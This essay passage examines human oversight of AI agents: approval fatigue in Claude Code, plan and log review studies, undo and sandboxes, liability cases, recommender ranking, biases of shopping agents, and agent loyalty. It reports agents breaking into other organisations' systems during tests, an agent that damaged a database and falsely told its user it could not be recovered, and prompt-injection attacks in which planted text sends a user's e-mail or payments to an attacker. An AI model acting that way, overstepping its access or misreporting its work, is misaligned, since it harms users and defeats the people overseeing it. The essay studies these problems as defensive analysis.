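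Developers have had similar trouble controlling their own agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the companies' tests. Better user controls can't solve this problem alone if developers can't rely on an agent to respect its limits.

### Asking before every action

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it in progress and reviewing the results. An approval prompt seems to offer the tightest control, because the agent can't take the next step until a person agrees.

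Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had chosen a different setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", where people approve so often that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's figures show that users approve 97% of these prompts. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the actions were unwanted, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they would prefer a different one, and there is less to disagree with in a routine command.

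The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, and at some point the researchers changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were in a study, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

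Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943 and still let 110 through.

These results probably exaggerate the difference. The testers worked on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that did well in it. But the low stakes don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5% within a session, because they were low throughout.

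Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. A language model graded the harm in these sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and may have given the agent different kinds of work, so auto mode did not necessarily cause the difference. Still, manual approval sometimes failed to prevent harmful actions that the user had not asked for.

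Many programmers had already stopped approving every action. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips the permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users disabled a safeguard, as someone had done by silencing the whistle in the train. They kept the automation, which Shneiderman had expected uncertain users to switch off.

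New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. With experience, the share rises above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic data. These users have not necessarily stopped supervising the agent, since interruptions also rise from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to check less in advance and intervene more while the agent is working, which may be sensible. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, gives another explanation for part of the increase in automatic approval. Manual approval was the default, and some users may have taken time to switch to the setting they preferred.

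### What people miss in a plan

Reading one plan takes less effort than approving a hundred commands, and a user who reads the plan first can correct a misunderstanding before it causes harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started work, some could approve or change each action as it worked, and some could do both. The rest only received the agent's results.

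Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But the agent got the right result 54% of the time with no intervention and 56% of the time when people could change both the plan and the actions. The difference was not statistically significant.

Letting people intervene helped with some tasks and hurt with others. For a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It got the trip right 6% of the time by itself and 23% of the time when people could correct its actions. For setting an alarm, the original plan was already correct, and letting people edit it reduced the success rate from 95% to 75%.

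He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. For the three tasks whose original plans had flaws, no more than 27% of the people in any group judged the plan correctly, and being able to edit it made no reliable difference. Participants involved in both planning and execution also found the work more demanding.

The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, and all the transactions were simulated. Newer agents write better plans, but their remaining errors won't necessarily be easier to notice. He et al. suggested that people trusted bad plans because the plans looked plausible, and a better model's bad plans may look even more plausible.

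### What people miss in a log

A log of what the agent did should at least help people find a mistake afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser. It shows a plan, a description of each action and screenshots, and prompts the user for approval before doing anything irreversible. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once and could intervene in any of them.

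Participants still missed important errors. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In another, a participant trying to order a Hawaiian pizza ended up with garlic puffs and fries in the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but only two had been added in the browser, so reading the log carefully could not have revealed the mistake.

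The researchers then tried several ways to summarise the log. Their final version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used it and found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the original display. (A standard deviation measures how much results typically vary.) But accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the original display.

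Twelve participants are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The increase in confidence is still worrying, because it means a clearer display can reassure people about wrong answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Logs also take time to read. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that most oversight tools assume users have the time and motivation to inspect things carefully. In practice, users often have only a short wait of unpredictable length while the agent works. Maes had recommended agents to people whose attention was already overstretched, and they are the least likely to spend that wait reading a log.

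### Confidence and missed errors

The October 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues, including Maes, comes closest to testing what she asked for in 1997. Thirty-six people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment identified the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained an error that the check did not cover. The researchers had told participants that passing did not guarantee correct code.

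Participants readily identified the faulty code when the check failed, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in the faulty code as in the code they had repaired.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants resolved the hidden error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so people may become used to delegating without getting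 better at checking the results.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Six people completed those 11 tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop fits the older finding that people monitor automation less well when it seems consistently reliable.

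One participant in a preliminary interview study said of an agent, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked. This can be a reasonable choice when the task is unimportant, and several participants said they checked important work more carefully. But some realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention.

To warn users who are likely to miss an error, a designer needs a way to identify them. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably showed whether someone would catch an error. Participants' own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, provided the researchers compared each rating with that person's usual one.

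If Maes required only that users feel in control, her standard was too low. The participants felt confident and could inspect and change everything, yet they still approved most of the hidden errors. Her stronger requirement was that people understand what an agent does and where its limits are, and many still don't. It is unclear whether better design can solve this problem, which remains difficult after three decades of improved interfaces.

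### Undo and narrower permissions

Shneiderman (2020) argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. He treated the two as separate dimensions and argued that designers should often aim for high levels of both. In *Human Responsibility for Autonomous Agents*, Shneiderman (2007) had already given examples of systems that became more automated while people kept control, such as chemical plants, power systems and air traffic control.

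Those examples show that people can control automated systems, but control is easier there than with a personal agent. Plant operators are trained, and they work with systems designed for a limited set of tasks. A person who asks an agent to tidy an inbox has no training, and the task may be new to both the person and the agent. A better example for ordinary users is the lift, which firefighters and furniture movers can take over temporarily without understanding the rules that normally determine where it stops.

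The coding experiment also supports Shneiderman because people handled errors well when the interface made them visible. Exposing hidden errors should therefore help more than asking users to concentrate harder. Automatic tests can expose some programming mistakes, and an agent that books a hotel could show the requested dates and price limit next to the actual booking. But no test can flag a requirement the user forgot to mention.

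Undo helps even when nobody notices the error at first, as long as someone notices it eventually. A rough calculation shows why it also makes approval prompts more useful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times in a session, each prompt takes 5 seconds, and one of the actions is harmful. The prompts take 500 seconds, or just over 8 minutes. If the user catches the harmful action 13.6% of the time, as in Anthropic's experiment, the prompts save time on average only if the harm would take more than this long to repair:

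8.3 minutes ÷ 0.136 ≈ 61 minutes

At the 5% rate found late in a session, the figure rises to about 167 minutes. If 98 of the actions are easy to undo and the agent asks only about the other two, including the harmful one, the prompts take 10 seconds in all. Even at the 13.6% rate, they are worthwhile if the harm would take more than 74 seconds to repair. People would probably also be more attentive to two prompts than to a hundred. This is a version of Horvitz's rule that counts demands on the user's attention as a drawback.

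Few actions may need such prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers appeared to be irreversible. But that can still be a large number of actions, and restoring an old version of a file doesn't make a published secret private again. Lemkin recovered his database because a working copy existed, even though the agent had told him otherwise. Users should therefore be able to find and use the undo control without the agent's help.

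Narrower permissions prevent some mistakes that people would miss. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent doing development work could not damage the live databases. Programmers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can't reach other files or the internet. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability.

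That inconvenience leads people to widen the permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. For most of them, the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic's auto mode protects users partly by ignoring the broadest of these rules, even though users chose them.

Auto mode became the default for most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. The evidence suggests that most users will be safer with the classifier than with constant prompts, but the classifier doesn't give them the understanding Maes wanted. Users now have to trust one Anthropic program they can't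 fully predict to supervise another.

### Who answers for an agent

Shneiderman divided the blame for his blurred photographs among himself, Wexelblat and the camera's manufacturer. Maes took the simpler view that people should be responsible for their software agents, as for any other software that runs on their behalf.

Her claim that people *should* be responsible is a moral view, which events can't prove right or wrong. Her other claim, that agents are no different from software in general, is easier to test. An error on a banking website might be the customer's, such as typing the wrong amount, or the bank's, such as miscalculating the interest. Fowler's egg purchase fits neither case. He made a reasonable request, and the model chose to buy those eggs without a specific instruction from him or OpenAI.

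Courts can assign responsibility without deciding who made each choice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterward. The airline refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

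In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument as "remarkable", saying it amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Daly, Allan and Low, 2024). The airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

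The decision supports Maes. A lawyer's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024), describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that companies had programmed in advance. But the facts were easy, because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website, the chatbot only gave information, and the customer had done nothing wrong. A small-claims tribunal's ruling also doesn't bind other courts. The case doesn't settle who pays when a customer's own agent misunderstands a request and buys something from an innocent shop.

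Shneiderman worried more about how people talk than about the law. He argued that agent language undermined human responsibility, and said in 1997 that he could show numerous press articles in which the computer seemed to be the responsible party. Coverage of the Lemkin incident followed this pattern, with headlines that repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". But Replit's chief executive apologised and promised changes, so the language did not stop the company from accepting responsibility.

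In a 2020 experiment, Ziv Epstein and three colleagues asked people about a picture made with AI. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how people divided credit and responsibility among those involved. This supports Shneiderman's view that words matter, but not the stronger claim that people will stop holding anyone responsible, which is still unresolved.

Oversight can also shift responsibility onto someone who has little control. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for not guarding against drivers relying too much on automation. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame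 for a failure in a system they only partly controlled.

Approval prompts could have the same effect. A company might say the user approved the harmful command, even though its own experiment found that most people would have approved it. Someone who ignores a clear warning deserves some of the blame. But if a company knows that users catch only one dangerous command in seven, it can't reasonably treat their approval as proof that they understood the risk.

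The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, addressed part of this problem soon after the debate. It allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. It also lets people cancel some transactions if they made a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent and had no chance to correct it. This would help a shopper who typed 11 instead of 1 into a badly designed online shop, but it does not clearly help someone like Fowler, who typed what he meant and whose own agent made the mistake.

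## Whose interests an agent serves

An agent can make no mistakes and still serve someone other than its user. In Shneiderman and Maes, Maes said people would need software to "represent us and act on our behalf", much as a travel agent does. But while American travel agents of the time acted for their customers, airlines paid them commissions, typically about 10% of the fare.

Maes gave a clearer example in an interview with the online magazine Edge. She had spent a month or two researching a new Saab, until she knew what the car had cost the dealer and the lowest price the dealer would accept. She thought it a shame that the next buyer would have to repeat the research, and wanted agents to pass on what people had learned. Such an agent would clearly help buyers unless a car dealer ran it.

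Lanier expected an "arms race" between agents and advertising agencies trying to control them. Recommenders were the first big test of his forecast because they reached a mass market long before shopping agents did.

### Predicting a click and serving a want

Developers train a recommender to predict actions it can record, such as clicking, replying or watching to the end, because it can't observe what people want. The company then decides how much each action should count.

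Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. For each post, the program estimated how likely the reader was to react in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) + other reactions

Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.1 + 0.07 = 0.17. An infuriating political post with a 5% chance of each reaction scores 0.03 + 0.68, or about 0.70, so it ranks higher even though the reader is four times as likely to like the photo.

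The formula also included a weight of −74 for reactions such as asking to see fewer posts like this. A 1% chance of such a reaction would lower the political post's score to about −0.04, and the photo would rank above it. But annoyed readers often scroll on, or write an angry reply, which raises the score of similar posts.

Counting time instead of replies doesn't solve the problem. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Even if a program predicts perfectly how long people will spend on social media, some of what it predicts is use they would rather avoid.

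Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's program chose for 806 users in early 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Of the political posts the program chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Participants slightly preferred the program's choices overall, but not its political ones. Predictions of how users would react were therefore a fairly good guide to what they wanted, except for the posts that made them angry.

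Two later experiments tested how such ranking affects people. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign and gave them a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for ten days. Showing people less content that was hostile to the other party or to democratic norms made them about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them colder by about the same amount. The effect is small, though the researchers compared it to about three years of ordinary change in American attitudes.

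Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Switching the ranking off had no comparable opposite effect. People had followed new accounts while the ranking was on and kept following them after it was off.

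The experiments show that a company's choice of ranking can influence its users in ways they did not request, but not that X intended these effects or that users disliked their feeds. Piccardi's extension also worked without X's cooperation, so a program that serves the user can sometimes correct a company's ranking.

### Feedback buttons

People who dislike their recommendations can press a button to say so. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them reject a video with one click. The click activated one of YouTube's own buttons, except in a control group, where it sent nothing to YouTube. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

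Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and deleting a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented only 12% and "Not interested" only 11%.

Paul Resnick, who had helped create GroupLens thirty years earlier, got a very different result in 2024 with Alexander Liu and Siqi Wu. They used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly tried to remove it from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best. It removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page, but had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

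The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and were more consistent than people, who may reject one cookery video and watch another the next evening. Together, the two studies suggest that "Not interested" works for someone who uses it persistently, but that an ordinary user who presses it occasionally won't notice much difference. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users for the 2024 study, 44% did not know the button existed.

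In December 2025 Instagram began showing some users an editable list of the topics it had inferred they liked. This is close to what Maes advised in 1997 and would partly satisfy Lanier. But the list doesn't include the weights that determine what counts as success.

### What people gain from ranking, and the right to switch it off

Personalised ranking also helps people find things they would otherwise have missed. Kevin Zielnicki and colleagues (2025), several of them at Netflix, used viewing records to estimate that people would watch 12% less if the company replaced its recommender with a simple list of popular titles, and 4% less if it used an older method of personalisation. Their choices would also become less varied. Most of the benefit came from matching people with suitable titles, especially moderately popular ones, rather than from just putting titles in front of them.

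Viewing time is an imperfect measure of value, for the reasons above, and these figures come from a model. Still, the increase in variety is evidence against Lanier's prediction that agents would recreate television's "lowest-common-denominator approach". Netflix also has a reason to keep subscribers reasonably satisfied, since most of its revenue comes from subscriptions they can cancel.

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. This may be a chronological feed or a list of what is popular locally. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve this choice for Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands, because the apps kept returning them to the profiled feed.

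The rule lets users opt out, but they have to give up the useful personalisation along with the rest. It also can't undo the effects the ranking has already had, as with the people on X who kept following their new accounts. A better option for many users would be a personalised feed whose goals they could choose.

### Kasbah's simple loyalty

Kasbah, the haggling program from Maes's lab, had no such conflict of interest. In her example of the CD offered at $12 with a floor of $9, the owner also chose how quickly the agent would lower the price over the two months. An "anxious" agent lowered it in a straight line, while a "cool-headed" or "greedy" one kept it high for longer. If t is the share of the two months that has passed, curves with the shapes Kasbah used would give these prices:

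anxious: 12 − 3t  
cool-headed: 12 − 3t²  
greedy: 12 − 3t³

Halfway through, the three agents would ask for $10.50, $11.25 and about $11.63, and all would come down to $9 at the end. Maes told her imaginary agent to be "really tough", which means choosing the greedy curve. If a buyer offered more than the agent's current price, the agent sold at the buyer's price.

*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger, Maes and colleagues, describes a six-hour trial at a symposium on 30 October 1996. Each of the 171 participants received three objects and 50 units of play money. They used 20 kiosks to create agents that bought and sold items such as mugs, cameras and chocolates, and they were paged when an agent made a deal. At the end of the day, a bottle of wine cost 70 units.

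The participants created 625 agents, and 510 of them made deals. The organisers added some agents near the end to get rid of leftover goods. Agents using the frugal strategy paid about 25 units for a mug, while those using the anxious strategy paid about 45. Participants changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average, and some skipped sessions to watch their agents.

Earlier tests had suggested that people were uncomfortable giving this job to an agent whose behaviour was complex, so Chavez and colleagues had made theirs simpler. They concluded that users' trust would limit such agents more than AI technology would. The trial used play money and had friendly organisers, so it couldn't show how a determined cheat would affect that trust. The group was already planning a longer trial at MIT, in which people could report anyone who failed to honour a deal.

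One participant manipulated the market by spreading a false rumour that everybody would get a free watch. Owners hurried to change their agents' prices, and the price of watches collapsed until people learned the truth. The rumour could not have influenced the agents directly, because they could process only two messages: a question about the current price and a binding offer.

### Language models as shoppers

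A language-model agent can read anything a seller writes, which makes it more useful than Kasbah and also easier to influence. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as crispy flautas and live music, and received no value from a purchase that lacked any of them:

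benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, they are worth $22 to the customer, so buying them for $10 at a restaurant with live music gives a benefit of $12. Paying $8 at a restaurant without music gives a benefit of −$8, which is worse than buying nothing.

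When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, the better models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they got more search results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

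The agents also had a strong tendency to accept the first offer. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Nobody had bribed these agents, but a business that knew of this tendency could profit from it at its customers' expense.

The researchers also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, including fake Michelin recognition, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competing restaurants, and text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. According to Microsoft's summary of the results, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attempts, but the fake instructions led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

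Honest sellers can influence agents too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions and varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to estimate how each affected what the agents bought.

Position strongly affected which product the agents chose. For GPT-4.1, the top row added 1.045 to a product's score and the first column added 1.122. In the study's statistical model, a product's chance of selection is proportional to *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of its score, so a product at the top left is e^(1.045 + 1.122), or about 8.7, times as likely to be chosen as an identical one at the bottom right. If all the products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, while an unbiased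 agent would choose each 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 also favored the top row, but among columns it favored the middle two.

Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much, and neither did giving them a plain list of product data instead of a picture of the page. One update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller might suddenly lose customers without changing anything.

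The agents reacted sensibly to large differences in price and ratings but sometimes missed small ones. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, failure rates ranged from zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71.7% for GPT-4o. The agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those the shop labelled "Overall Pick". An openly paid advertisement can therefore backfire with an agent, which gives sellers a reason to look for less obvious ways to influence it.

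One such method is to rewrite the product description, which Allouah and colleagues had another AI system do using sales data from competing products. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. The result fits Lanier's image of advertisers attracting agents as flowers attract bees, although the rewriting system learned from sales figures without examining the agents' internal workings.

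There is also some evidence for his claim that agents would be more alike than people are. In the stapler experiment, some brands never sold. But the models often made different choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The agents had no information about the customer, only an instruction to choose something good for "a typical person", so their choices were bound to be more uniform than the choices of agents with information about their users.

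All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer simple mistakes, but their preferences may not be harder for sellers to exploit, because sellers can use newer models too.

### Prompt injection

The disguised instructions in the Microsoft experiment are an example of prompt injection. A language model receives both its user's request and the pages it reads as text, and has no completely reliable way to tell which words are instructions. If a hotel review contains a sentence telling AI agents to forward their user's e-mail, an agent may do so, though a person would ignore it. The attacker doesn't need to break into the user's computer, because the agent already has permission to open the mailbox.

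The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the danger is greatest when an agent has three things: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. But a useful personal agent usually needs all three, because it has to read the user's mail and calendar, look things up on the web and write to people.

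Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, use other programs to detect them, and require approval for risky actions. These defenses have helped. When Anthropic tested a browser agent in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protection and 11.2% with it. In November the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, though in a different test. Even a 1% rate could be serious on a popular website, because if 100,000 agents read the planted text, the attacker would gain control of 1,000 of them.

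### Advertising in assistants

Companies that offer assistants can also sell influence over them directly. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see, except in the EU, Britain and South Korea. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for people on the free plan or the cheapest subscription. It said the advertisements would be labelled and separate from the answers, that they would not influence the answers, and that advertisers would not see conversations. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising.

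OpenAI's rules resemble the old separation between a newspaper's articles and its advertisements. The rules are sensible, but outsiders will find it hard to check that a commercial relationship never affects an answer. Users are unlikely to notice either. Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, labelled advertisements, or unlabelled ones. People had trouble spotting the unlabelled advertisements and rated the answers containing them more highly. When they learned about the advertisements, they described them as manipulative.

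Lanier's forecast that advertising would become the art of controlling agents came true in another form well before 2007. By then, companies were paying for places beside Google's search results, and an industry advised websites on how to rank higher in the unpaid ones. Lanier expected bribery and hacking, and both happened, but he didn't say that the companies running the software would sell access to it themselves, openly and by auction. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who wanted their products to appear higher in its own shop.

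In *Who Owns the Future?*, Lanier emphasized the data more. The Awl's *Advertising and The Future of the Less-Evil Internet* (2013) quotes his view that the main business of digital networking had become making "ultrasecret mega-dossiers" about people. That view fits the history of recommenders better than his 1990s picture, in which advertisers manipulate an agent designed to serve its user.

His prediction that ordinary people without inside knowledge would become invisible is still open. The unsold staplers show how products could become invisible, but so far few purchases go through agents. His fear that people would simplify themselves to suit their software is also open, because nobody has the measurements that would settle it.

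Maes assumed that an agent represents its user. This is least true of free recommenders, as she now largely accepts. It was true of Kasbah, and it is broadly true of spam filters, because a mail company gains nothing by delivering junk it wasn't paid to deliver. It may or may not prove true of personal agents.

### Whittaker and Chilson on trusting agents with personal information

On 22 October 2026, Meredith Whittaker and Neil Chilson debated in San Francisco whether people should stop trusting AI agents with their information. Whittaker is president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, and Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?* (2026) named Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots among the agents at issue.

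Whittaker gave the example of an agent organising a birthday party. It needs the user's contacts, calendar, credit card and browser, and perhaps their Signal messages, so that it can ask friends which day suits them. It must also act without asking about every step, and treat ordinary text as possible instructions. She argued that this combination invites prompt injection, and mentioned a Reddit comment that had hijacked Perplexity's browser and a Google Calendar attack that had turned on a smart home's boiler. She also cited Anthropic's 11% figure, which was more than a year old by then.

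Whittaker had raised a related problem earlier, according to Tiền Phong's *Chatbot AI không phải là bạn của bạn* ("AI chatbots are not your friends"), a Vietnamese account of her Bloomberg interview. Microsoft's head of AI had suggested that the company's Copilot assistant could do people's Christmas shopping in 2026. She replied that an agent with such wide access would amount to a kind of back door into Signal. Encryption protects a message between phones, but an agent can read it on the screen at either end. The agent can therefore also read messages from the user's friends, who never agreed to share them with it.

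Chilson began with what he called the bargain of the past 20 years, in which companies collected data that people couldn't use themselves, sold advertisements against it, and used the money to pay for useful services. He argued that agents reverse this because people can now put their own data to work. He uses one to monitor his family's finances, for example. In the past, he said, only the wealthy could delegate such tasks. (Maes and Negroponte had made the same argument about equality in the 1990s, and Lanier had replied that truly disadvantaged people needed food and shelter more than they needed network tools.)

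Chilson's best argument in the transcript published by Open to Debate was that agents can protect privacy. People skip privacy policies and awkward security tools because they get bored or confused, which agents don't. On the morning he spoke, he had typed six words to Muse, and it had asked five large data brokers to remove him. He said that agents "can stand on our side of the glass" and help people watch the companies that track them.

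Whittaker answered that in most cases "the agents aren't ours", and named Muse. This is a good point, because Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and opting out of five data brokers does not limit what Meta itself learns. But Chilson's example still has value, because it shows that an agent can serve its user's interests against everyone except the company that runs it. He wanted the opt-outs, few people would do them by hand, and they went against the brokers' interests.

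Her own standard is that trust should come with verification, and she invited the audience to inspect Signal's code instead of taking her word for it. Inspecting the code works for a messaging service, but it would not be enough for an agent, because a language model's code doesn't show which hotel it will choose. Chilson said that people would learn to improve agents by using them, but a user can't easily learn from a leak or a biased choice that they never notice.

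On the evidence so far, Whittaker is right about giving one agent access to everything, and Chilson is right that refusing to use agents would leave people with the trackers they already have. People could sensibly let an agent handle data brokers or compare prices while keeping it away from private messages, though companies will press for more access. Riley (2026) argues in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* that which model an agent uses now matters less than whether it can manage someone's e-mail and finances. Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, which works to let people move their data between services.

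### How to tell whether an agent is loyal

User satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent is loyal to its users, as Tang's participants showed. A better test would compare the agent's choices when its operator has something to gain with its choices when the operator doesn't.

Suppose two hotels suit a traveller equally well, but one charges $100 and the other charges $120 and pays the agent's operator a commission. Researchers send the agent the same request thousands of times, with the commission switched on for half of them. If the agent picks the more expensive hotel 5% of the time without the commission and 12% of the time with it, 5 percentage points are ordinary error and the other 7 are disloyalty. The disloyalty costs travellers an average of 0.07 × $20 = $1.40 per booking. An agent that picked the more expensive hotel 12% of the time with or without the commission would cost travellers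 just as much, but fixing it would require better engineering rather than a different owner.

The same method would work for labels, position and sellers' wording. A loyal agent's choices should change with the things its user cares about, such as price or distance from the station, and stay the same when only the labels, position or wording change. Researchers should also check where the user's data goes by giving the agent invented details and watching for them in advertisements.

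Outsiders can't switch a company's commissions on and off, and a company could train a preference into the model before anyone tested it. Regulators or independent auditors would need access to the real system. Without that access, researchers could still compare an agent's choices before and after its operator signs a deal with a seller, or compare its choices with those of an agent whose operator has no such deal. They could also present each company's agent with cases where the user clearly should cancel that company's subscription, and ask whether the user should cancel.
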